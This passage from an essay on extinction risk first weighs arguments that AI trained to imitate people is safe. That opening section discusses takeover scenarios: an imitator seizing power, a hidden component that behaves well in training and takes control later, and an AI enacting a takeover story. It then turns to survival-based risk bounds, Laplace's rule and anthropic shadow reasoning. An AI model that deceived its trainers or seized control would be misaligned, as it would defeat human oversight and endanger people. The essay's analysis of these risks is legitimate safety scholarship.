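Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments that something could go wrong inside such a system. One is that a system trained on examples of people working towards a goal could learn to pursue the goal in the best possible way, which might include seizing power first. They answer that even the most careful human work looks nothing like a takeover, so a good imitator would learn the difference. Another is that a hidden part of the system with its own goal could behave well during training and take control later. They answer that this part wouldn't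 improve the system's predictions, so training would tend to gradually remove it, though they admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

The main argument drew an objection before the article appeared. In April 2024, Vasco Grilo shared a preprint of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Matthew Barnett commented that he agreed with the conclusion but found the reasoning weak. He wrote that nobody has controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, which doesn't show that nobody would choose to, and that there is no data on what a person would do with that much power. Barnett expected imitation learners to be safe because he doubted that they would become powerful enough to take over, but he thought it unwise to rely on their weakness in the long run.

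Grilo replied that very few people try to gain the abilities needed to control humanity. Someone who receives $10 million will usually invest it safely and enjoy it rather than risk it all to reach $10 trillion. People also tend to gain power slowly, and a good imitator would do the same. There would probably be many imitators, so any one of them would be unlikely to overpower all the others. Grilo also argued that people often want power because they want praise, and extinction would leave nobody to give it.

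Barnett wasn't persuaded about power. He thought many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if the share were below 10%. He was "pretty confident" that most people wouldn't want extinction, but stressed that he was extrapolating to circumstances nobody has experienced.

Barnett is right about control. No one has ruled the world, but that is what we would expect if many people wanted to and none could. Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction is stronger because it doesn't depend on that fact. Most people are visibly attached to their families and friends, and that attachment would probably survive a great increase in power. But an AI that imitated people's wish for power as well as their affection might still take control, even if it then kept everyone alive.

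Part of the article also relies on human inability. One of the six arguments concerns an imitator that writes a story about an AI taking over the world and then acts it out. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors can't write plans that would work, so an imitation of a human author couldn't either. This is reasonable for a system with human abilities, but not for a superintelligent one. Even a perfect imitation of one person could become something new if it ran a thousand times faster, or if 200,000 copies worked together. No human has been in that position, so there would be no human behaviour to copy.

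In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want extinction, or at least the death of a large share of humanity, and that someone could train an AI to imitate them. Grilo answered that such people were unlikely to train the most powerful models, since Google's Gemini had cost $630 million. In his view, the danger depends on what share of the world's resources people who want extinction control, because those who want to prevent it could use powerful AI too.

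Even AIs that faithfully imitated ordinary people could be a problem in large numbers. If one person in ten million would try to cause extinction in a given year, a perfect imitation of humanity would include such people at the same rate. By the earlier calculation, 200,000 independent imitators with the necessary means would give a yearly chance of an attempt of about 2%. Training on the behaviour of a few carefully chosen people might avoid this, as long as those people would behave just as well with far more power than they have ever had.

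Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to AI that imitates people. They consider advanced systems much more dangerous if they use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn a reward, for long-term planning. Developers often combine the two methods by rewarding a model for success and penalising it for straying too far from an imitation of people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) described all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners of this kind. They also found that developers can't rely on the penalty to control an advanced system when the model it has to stay close to only predicts what a trusted person would do.

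## What does 300,000 years of survival say about the risk per year?

Premise 4 of the reply is that extinction is improbable because humans have survived for about 300,000 years. This reasoning is right for natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and disease, and a short calculation shows roughly how improbable extinction from them is.

### An upper limit on natural risk

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates an upper limit from how long people have survived, which covers all natural hazards at once. Nobody can estimate the rate by counting past human extinctions, because there have been none, and adding up the known hazards would miss any that scientists haven't discovered.

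Suppose the hazard rate is the same every year, and call it *r*. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of surviving *t* years in a row is (1 − *r*)^*t*. When *r* is small, this is almost exactly

P(surviving *t* years) = exp(−*rt*)

where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. If it had been 1 in a million, the chance would have been 82%. So a long record makes high rates very hard to believe.

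To turn this into a limit, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared the likelihood of each rate with that of a very low one, 1 in 100 million, under which survival would have been almost certain. They rejected a rate if its relative likelihood fell below a chosen cutoff. A cutoff of one tenth rejects rates that make the record more than ten times less probable than the very low rate does, which gives a limit of ln(10)/*t*, or 2.3 divided by the number of years. For a cutoff of one millionth, the limit is 13.8 divided by the number of years.

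| Start of the record | Length (years) | Yearly limit at one tenth | Yearly limit at one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

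The limits in the top row are the most cautious, because the Moroccan fossil may have had a more primitive skull and the longer records include other species. Even so, a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is only about 0.1% per century.

A likelihood of one millionth outweighs almost any prior. Someone would end up undecided between a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 and a very low one only if they had started out thinking the higher risk was a million times more probable.

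The figures are also upper limits, not estimates. Survival for 200,000 years is nearly as probable at an annual risk of 1 in a million as at 1 in a billion, so we can't use the record to tell which is closer to the truth. The simple formula also doesn't account for the fact that only survivors can do the calculation.

### Other species

Extinction rates in other species provide a check that doesn't rely on human survival. The highest fossil-based estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a typical species a 1 in 556,000 chance of dying out in a given year. Another estimate is 0.4, or 1 in 2.5 million. Both risks are well below the upper limits derived from humans' 200,000 years of survival.

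Our closest relatives survived as species for somewhat less time than most mammals. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk of extinction is constant over time, those medians imply yearly risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Our ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction, so the purely natural rate may have been lower.

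The highest mammal estimate does conflict with the limit in the bottom row of the table. At a yearly risk of 1 in 556,000, a species would have less than a 3% chance of lasting two million years. But *Homo* is a genus, and a genus can outlive most of its species, so its survival is weaker evidence about the risk to any one species. The 200,000-year limits are safer to use.

Known disasters fit those limits too. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more common, with one every 17,000 years by a recent estimate, but they can't usually cause human extinction. The largest of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa did well before and after it.

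Over 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, as people who think extinction is likely sometimes point out. A low yearly risk can produce that figure because extinctions have accumulated over such a long time. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, which corresponds to an average lifespan of 500,000 years. If the number of living species had stayed constant for 541 million years, with that average lifespan, the full set of species would have been replaced more than a thousand times. About 99.9% of all species would now be extinct, yet any living species would have only a 0.02% chance of dying out in the next century. Similarly, we can't infer much about a healthy 30-year-old's risk of dying in the coming year from the fact that most people who have ever lived are dead.

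The 99% figure does show that species don't last forever, which is a reason to reject the idea that humanity is naturally immortal. But it is a poor guide to the risk of extinction in the next hundred years.

### Has the risk stayed the same?

The calculation assumes a constant hazard rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that if the rate varied, the same formula limits its average over the whole period. A limit on the average can't rule out a high risk that began recently. Suppose the yearly risk was zero for 199,900 years and then 1% for the last hundred. The average would be 1 in 200,000, well below the limit, and the chance of surviving to the present would be about 37%.

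Most natural hazards seem unlikely to have increased recently. Human activity hasn't made asteroids hit the Earth more often, for example. People are also far more numerous than their ancestors, live in more places and eat a greater variety of food, all of which should make extinction less likely. An upper limit based on the past would then be higher than necessary for the present, but still valid.

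Epidemics are harder to classify because a new disease may come from wild animals, as it could have 100,000 years ago, but aircraft can now carry it to every continent within days. In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. Earlier analysts had inferred that such pandemics must be rare because there have been almost none. Manheim objects that they overlooked selection bias in the historical data and the possibility that the risk changes over time.

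The old record still provides a starting point. Suppose natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as before, or 870 times if the strictest limit in the table is right. Travel and crowded cities might have raised the danger that much, but medicine, sanitation and border closures reduce it. Multiplying the number of infections is also much easier than multiplying the ways a disease can reach isolated people.

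Researchers disagree about whether natural epidemics are becoming more dangerous. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises a widely used estimate of 3.3 million deaths a year from outbreaks, because the 1918 influenza pandemic alone increases it almost tenfold. That pandemic happened before antibiotics. The criticism concerns yearly deaths, not extinction, but it shows how much one old event can affect an estimate of present risk.

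Researchers who have estimated the risks from both natural and engineered pandemics put the risk from engineered ones much higher. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports that participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 0.05% for the chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 2% for an engineered one. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at 0.01% over a century, about 300 times lower than his figure for engineered ones. The low estimates for natural disease are supported by a long record, but the technology for engineering disease has almost no record, so the high estimates rely on judgement.

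### Did our ancestors nearly die out?

Survival might look less reassuring if our ancestors had come very close to extinction. Hu and colleagues (2023) claimed they did in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. They analysed the DNA of 3,154 living people and inferred that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed that small for about 117,000 years.

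The claim relies on how many people in a sample carry each genetic variant. Some variants occur in only one person, others in two, three or more, and the number of variants in each group depends partly on how large the population was in the past. The team developed a method called FitCoal to find a population history that would produce the observed numbers.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, found it puzzling that the bottleneck appeared in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a bottleneck in their shared ancestors 900,000 years ago should have left traces in both groups.

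Deng and colleagues then tested FitCoal on a case where they knew the answer. They constructed a population history with only a mild decline, chosen to produce almost the same counts as the severe bottleneck, and simulated 216 stretches of DNA from it. Two other methods recovered roughly the true history, but FitCoal inferred a sudden, severe bottleneck. They concluded that the original finding was probably a statistical artefact. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, also found that a model with the bottleneck fitted the data worse than one without it.

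Archaeologists also had doubts. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*, Nick Ashton of the British Museum noted that many sites in Africa and Eurasia date from the supposed bottleneck, so any population crash probably affected a limited group. The team behind the claim replied that the people at the Eurasian sites may not have been our ancestors. That could reconcile the sites with the genetics, but it would also mean that other humans survived while our ancestors' population crashed. In Science News' *Extreme cold may have nearly wiped out human ancestors 900,000 years ago*, the population geneticist Stephan Schiffels objected that the method can't date such events so precisely. He added that others had studied the same DNA for years without reporting a similar decline.

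A milder fall in numbers remains possible. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* had earlier estimated that the number of breeding individuals fell from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago.

Even if the severe bottleneck was real, it would show both that our ancestors once had little margin for error and that a very small population could last for nearly 5,000 generations, far longer than the 40 generations in the usual definition of a minimum viable population. By the usual ratio, 1,280 breeding individuals could mean a total population of 6,400 to 12,800. The crash would also have happened long before *Homo sapiens* appeared, so it doesn't affect the limits on yearly risk drawn from 200,000 years of survival.

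### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

The same formula works for newer hazards, but the record is much shorter. Counting from 1945, people have survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. Dividing 2.3 by 81 gives a limit of about 2.8% a year at a relative likelihood of one tenth. At one millionth, the limit is about 16% a year.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 81 years | Chance of extinction in the next 100 years |
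|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 2.8% | 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, people would probably die out within a century, but they would still have had a 44% chance of surviving the 81 years with nuclear weapons up to 2026. That survival is only about 2.2 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.01% as at 1%. People would have to survive with nuclear weapons for about 2,300 years to rule out yearly risks above 0.1% as firmly as the 81-year record rules out those above 2.8%.

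The yearly risk of extinction from existing nuclear arsenals may still be close to zero, since the evidence on blast, fallout and famine suggests that they can't kill everyone. That conclusion comes from studying the weapons and their effects, and our survival since 1945 adds very little support for it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, over four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the result depends on it. If only one nuclear war in 100,000 caused extinction, Kennedy's lower estimate would give a risk of about 1 in 300,000,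 which is below the 1 in 87,000 limit. The argument shows that a new hazard could easily exceed all the natural ones combined, but it doesn't establish that nuclear war does.

For a superintelligent system, *t* is zero, so the formula gives exp(0) = 1 whatever the hazard rate. The record therefore fits a negligible yearly risk and an enormous one equally well. About four years of survival since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would exclude only yearly risks above 44% from present AI systems. Those systems can't run their own power stations, so the limit wouldn't apply to a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

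The absence of superintelligent AI from the historical record is not evidence that it would be dangerous either. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent system would be likely to kill everyone has to argue from what it could do and what goals it might have.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The critic who put the base rate of human extinction at zero was correct about the observed frequency, but an event that has never happened may still be possible. To avoid giving such an event a probability of zero, forecasters often use the rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he thought the Earth was 5,000 years old, which would mean the sun had risen 1,826,213 times. The rule then gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it won't rise tomorrow.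 Laplace knew that anyone who understood astronomy should be far more confident that it will.

Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible chance of the event, from 0% to 100%, as equally probable. Averaged over all those possibilities, the chance of *n* trials without the event is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* trials without it is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the latter by the former gives the chance that *m* more quiet trials will follow *n* quiet ones. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

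P(at least one event in *m* further trials) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

If each year counts as one trial, 200,000 years of survival imply a 100/200,101 chance of extinction in the next century, or about 0.05%. With 81 years of survival, the chance of extinction in the next century is 100/182, or about 55%.

The 55% is high mainly because of the uniform prior. Before any years of survival are counted, that prior implies an expected risk of 50% in the first year and a 99% chance of extinction within the first century. It also gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the yearly risk is below 0.1%. Eighty-one years without extinction lower the risk over the next century from 99% to 55%.

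*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same criticism. The rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had the bomb. The post recommends basing the first-year chance on comparable cases or common sense instead. If that chance is 1 in *k*, the formula becomes *m*/(*n* + *m* + *k* − 1), which is the same as Laplace's when *k* is 2.

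Statisticians often use another prior, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on risks close to 0% and 100%. After 81 quiet years, it lowers the chance for the next year from 1 in 83 to 1 in 164, and the chance for the next century from 55% to 33%. But it also starts with a 50% risk in the first year, so the post's objection still applies.

Both priors give zero probability to the hypothesis that the event can never happen. Under Laplace's rule, eventual extinction is therefore certain, however long people have already survived. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes an alternative that the British scientist Haldane proposed in 1932. It gives half of the prior to the hypothesis that the event never happens and spreads the other half evenly, as Laplace did. After 81 years without extinction, the probability of "never" rises to 82/83, or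 almost 99%. The chance of extinction in the next century is the remaining 1/83 multiplied by the 55% from Laplace's rule, or about 0.7%. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that Jeffreys also suggested reserving some of the prior for the extreme cases in Laplace's problem.

The table compares the chance of extinction in the next century under each of these priors.

| Prior | With no record | After 81 years | After 200,000 years |
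|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 99% | 55% | 0.05% |
| Jeffreys's prior | 94% | 33% | 0.02% |
| First-year risk of 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 8% | 0.05% |
| First-year risk of 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Half on "never" (Haldane) | 50% | 0.7% | 1 in 400 million |

After 200,000 years, the priors that allow for some risk give nearly the same answer, despite starting very far apart. Haldane's prior is the exception, but it isn't reasonable for natural extinction, since asteroids large enough to cause mass extinctions do hit the Earth. After 81 years, the answers still range from under 1% to 55%, because the record is too short to settle the disagreement. Haldane's prior is more defensible for nuclear weapons, which may be unable to kill everyone. But it also implies that no weapon people might build later will ever cause extinction.

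The estimate also depends on how much time counts as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while the other counts ten separate years and gets 52%. For the 81-year record, switching from years to centuries would lower the chance of extinction in the next century from 55% to 36%. Sevilla and Erdil propose a version that doesn't depend on the unit, in which the chance of an event is the future period divided by the sum of the past and future periods. This again gives a 55% chance of extinction in the next century. They warn that it still makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that it works poorly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

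For a superintelligent system, only the "no record" column applies, and it runs from 1% to 99%.

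## Can the record be trusted when only survivors can read it?

The limits on natural extinction risk are based on 200,000 years of human survival, which is taken as evidence that the yearly risk is low. But people can study their past only if their ancestors survived. Even if extinction had been very likely and humanity had simply been lucky, scientists today would still find a past without extinction. The worry is that the survival record therefore can't be used to estimate the risk.

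The historical record may be distorted by an observation selection effect, which arises when some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Ordinary research has a similar problem called survivorship bias. Someone who picks ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none has had a fatal heart attack. That is no evidence for the diet, because people who had died of heart attacks could not have been picked.

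### The anthropic shadow

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that could not appear in our record because they would have prevented our existence. The name comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which used a simple model to estimate how much their absence distorts the record.

Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, happens in a given period. Let *Q* be the chance that humanity survives it. People are alive afterwards if there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − *P*, or if there was one and they survived it, which has probability *PQ*. So the share of survivors who find an eruption in their past is

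*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose the chance of an eruption, *P*, is 0.5 and humanity's chance of surviving one, *Q*, is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 copies of the Earth. Eruptions happen on 500 of them, and humanity survives on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 planets without eruptions, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

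The gap widens as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If *Q* is zero, no one can ever find such an event in their past, however common such events are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Survival can bias the record of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, because nobody would be here to study a disaster that had killed our ancestors. The bias is smaller where scientists have evidence from beyond the Earth. For example, astronomers can count stellar explosions in other galaxies, which could not have killed our ancestors. The Moon's craters could provide a similar check on asteroid impacts, but scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about four billion years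 ago.

### Evidence from the Earth's age

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the date of the Earth's formation, rather than its survival, to estimate an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes.

Suppose that catastrophes sterilise any given region of space once every *τ* years on average. The chance that a region is still intact *t* years after the Big Bang is exp(−*t*/*τ*). If *τ* is short, few regions last long enough for planets to form late, so almost all observers live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

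Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* by exp(−*t*/*τ*) to find how likely an observer would be to live on a planet as young as ours. The chance would be 5% if *τ* were 2.5 billion years, 1% if it were 1.6 billion and 0.1% if it were 1.1 billion. They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once every billion years. They didn't need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that delay reduces the chance of survival by the same factor for early and late planets.

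In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2005) objected that the method fails for most hazards. An asteroid, for example, can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. A planet's chance of avoiding asteroids for its first few billion years is therefore the same whether it formed early or late, so its formation date is no evidence of how common such asteroids are. The method works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped the planet from forming.

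One hypothetical catastrophe of this kind is vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which thanks Kent for spotting loopholes, relies on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. For some other hazards, it relies on the survival of objects whose destruction would not have killed us. For example, if something had turned Mercury or Neptune into a black hole, people would still be here to notice.

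Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit does not generally cover disasters of human origin, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. Particle accelerators are an exception because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. Their list of cosmic hazards includes hostile robots that colonise space, but a limit on robots arriving from elsewhere does not cover machines that people might build.

### Thomas's reply

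Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that survivors can use their record like any other evidence. Whether survival is good evidence depends on how the survivors were selected. If a researcher had randomly picked ten young people on a Mediterranean diet and all of them had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

Thomas imagines a planet with one person in each generation. A supervolcanic eruption has an unknown chance *P* of occurring before each generation, and each eruption has a known chance *Q* of leaving life intact. Jack, who lives in a late generation, finds that eruptions preceded a certain share of the generations so far. Thomas thinks that if the record is long enough, Jack should conclude that *P* is close to that share. He defends this by comparing Jack with two other people.

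Jacob flips a coin to find out how often it lands heads. Each time it does, there is a fixed chance that his dog will bark, but the dog never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence, because for a given number of heads, the chance of silence is the same however likely the coin was to land heads. In this analogy, heads are eruptions and barks are fatal eruptions.

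Jill lives on Mars, which has no volcanic danger, and studies the Earth's record from there. She would have been alive to discover a fatal eruption on Earth, so she faces no anthropic shadow. Thomas argues that she can estimate *P* just as Jacob estimates the bias of his coin.

Jack and Jill can know all the same facts about the Earth's history, including that both of them exist. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given only their shared evidence, each is equally likely to be Jack or Jill, whatever *P* is. So learning that he is Jack gives him no reason to estimate *P* differently from Jill.

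### Twenty generations and two eruptions

Suppose Jack belongs to the 20th generation, there have been two eruptions, and each had a 10% chance of sparing life. The likelihood of this record is

190 × *P*² × (1 − *P*)¹⁸ × 0.1²

There are 190 ways to place two eruptions among 20 generations. The last factor is the chance that neither eruption killed everyone.

| Chance of an eruption (*P*) | Two eruptions in 20 generations | Neither is fatal | Both |
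|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9% | 1% | 0.189% |
| 10% | 28.5% | 1% | 0.285% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 1% | 0.137% |
| 53% | 0.0076% | 1% | 0.000076% |

The 53% in the bottom row is what Jack would get if he tried to correct his observed 10% by inverting the formula from *Anthropic Shadow*. But the survival factor is 1% in every row, so it cancels when he compares the rows. With or without that factor, the record is about 3,800 times more probable if *P* is 10% than if *P* is 53%.

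The formula itself is correct. The next table splits the same likelihoods differently, starting with the chance that life survives all 20 generations.

| Chance of an eruption (*P*) | Life survives 20 generations | Two eruptions, given survival | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.8% | 0.47% | 0.189% |
| 10% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 0.285% |
| 20% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.137% |
| 53% | 0.00027% | 28.5% | 0.000076% |

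Among planets where life has survived, two eruptions are much more probable if the eruption rate is 53% than if it is 10%, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But at 53%, life would survive 20 generations only about once in 376,000 attempts. Survival is therefore strong evidence against such a high rate, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Thomas says that the shadow argument is a case of base-rate neglect, like that of a doctor who trusts a negative test result without considering how likely the patient was to have the disease.

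The example also shows that a short record is weak evidence, even after the bias is removed. Jack's record is only about twice as probable if the true chance is 10% as it is if the true chance is 20%, so he can't be confident that the true chance is close to 10%.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to the case where every eruption is fatal. Jack is then certain to find a past with no eruptions, but he should still conclude that they are rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should conclude that heads is unlikely.

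### Does your own existence count as evidence?

The comparison between Jacob and Jill is imperfect because eruptions affect how many people will ever live, while Jacob's coin presumably doesn't. This difference matters under some theories about how to reason from one's own existence.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Suppose two worlds are equally probable, one with 10 people and one with 100, and a man called Jacob exists in both. If you don't know who you are, your chance of being Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one. Learning that you are Jacob therefore favours the small world by ten to one. In the doomsday argument, the same reasoning applied to history implies that humanity is likely to die out sooner than other evidence suggests.

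Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is itself evidence for worlds with more observers. The large world has ten times as many people you could be, so it starts out ten times as probable as the small one. Learning that you are Jacob cancels this advantage, and the two worlds are equally probable again. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) similarly finds that the doomsday argument disappears completely if we treat ourselves as randomly chosen from all observers who might exist.

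*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes awkward consequences of both assumptions. Self-sampling requires deciding who counts as an observer, and different decisions can give different answers. Self-indication strongly favours any theory on which the universe is full of people, for that reason alone.

Instead of relying on either assumption, Thomas starts from the rule that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally expect it with that probability. This rule lets Jill treat an eruption like a coin toss. It conflicts with self-sampling if a person who doesn't yet know who they are also follows it, but Thomas thinks the rule matters more than what such a person should believe. He expects this step to be controversial, but it is reasonable because the alternative would make the odds of an ordinary coin toss depend on how many people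 might later exist because of it.

Even those who reject this choice may be unable to defend the anthropic shadow. Rose (2024) opened a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under the paper's own title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and a commenter called Trammell worked through a small example there. A world is equally likely to be safe or to have a 50% chance of ending after its first period. It lasts at most two periods, with one observer in each. An observer in the first period should put the chance of living in the dangerous world at 60% under self-sampling and 50% under self-indication. In the second period, the chance is one third under both assumptions, so the observer treats survival as evidence of safety either way.

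Lukas Finnveden replied that the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions can still disagree if there are several planets. Suppose there are two planets, and an observer in the second period started out thinking a 50% risk and a 10% risk were equally likely. The observer should then give the higher risk a probability of 38.5% under self-sampling and 35.7% under self-indication. Trammell answered that the difference came from the doomsday argument, which Finnveden found convincing. Both figures are below the observer's initial 50%, whereas a full anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 50%.

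A full anthropic shadow arises only if someone compares themselves solely with observers living at the same point in history and ignores how unlikely it was that anyone would be alive then. Trammell doubted that anyone endorses such a rule.

Brewer and colleagues propose multiplying the chance that a person with exactly your memories exists by the chance of being that person among all observers. In Trammell's example, this also gives one third.

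### Is it too late to learn from survival?

Another objection is that we already know we exist, so our existence can't tell us anything new. Astronomers have had the same dispute about life on Earth. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), the physicist Brandon Carter held that life here doesn't show whether life is common, because anyone asking the question must already be alive, so the probability of finding life on one's own planet is 1 under every hypothesis. Daniel Whitmire replied that we should ask how probable life was before it appeared. Similarly, a run of heads is evidence about a coin even after we know how the tosses landed.

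Whitmire's reply supports Thomas, but the issue is not settled. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper on interpretations of quantum physics, still treats it as disputed whether life is evidence or something to assume from the start. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that selection effects have the same structure whether or not they involve observers. If so, we don't need special rules to reason about our own survival.

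In the forum discussion, Will Howard raised a more practical objection, which he withdrew after thinking it through and simulating the game it was based on. In the game, each player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and anyone who draws red is out. The remaining players have seen only green balls, so they will all think their jars are safe, including those whose jars are dangerous. Howard had argued that they should therefore stick with their original estimate.

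For example, suppose half the players have jars with 1% red balls and half have jars with 20%. After 20 draws, about 82% of the players with safer jars have avoided a red ball and are still in the game, compared with only 1.2% of those with dangerous jars. About 99% of the remaining players therefore have safer jars. The few with dangerous jars will be badly misled, but each remaining player is right to think they probably aren't one of them.

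### How long do observers take to appear?

Before Thomas's paper, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether selection effects could undermine their limits on natural risk. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language, writing or science, before they could study their own history. They then calculated how probable our record would be given that humans had passed this step, using four models with different assumptions about the step's timing.

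| Model | How people become able to study their past | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step, equally likely at any time | At most a factor of two |
| 2 | One step that becomes more likely over time | Small unless an early start is almost impossible |
| 3 | Several steps in sequence | Small unless there are many steps |
| 4 | A fixed waiting time | Severe if the wait is nearly as long as the record |

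In the first model, the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year rises to at most about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises to about 1 in 12,000. The effect is small because a high extinction rate would leave little time for the step. Suppose the step takes a million years on average, but the species typically dies out within a thousand. The few lineages that succeed will usually do so within about a thousand years, so their scientists would still be surprised to find a past of 200,000 years.

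The fixed waiting time removes this protection, because no lineage can succeed early. If the wait is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years count as evidence, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 weakens to about 1 in 2,200. If the wait is the full 200,000 years, the record gives no limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed wait implausible because chance affects nearly all biological and cultural change. The second and third models give similarly severe results only if the chance of science developing within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion. Archaeological evidence suggests that the timing was more flexible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

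We can also check the record against other species, because we would be here to study it even if they had died out. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. An eruption that dangerous should have harmed our relatives too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. This makes it less likely that humans survived by extraordinary luck.

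Thomas thinks that even the fixed-wait model leaves the original limits unchanged. Reaching the stage of doing science required surviving until then, so it is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, and we should not take it for granted. When he includes it, the likelihood becomes

P(observers have appeared by now, given survival) × exp(−*rt*)

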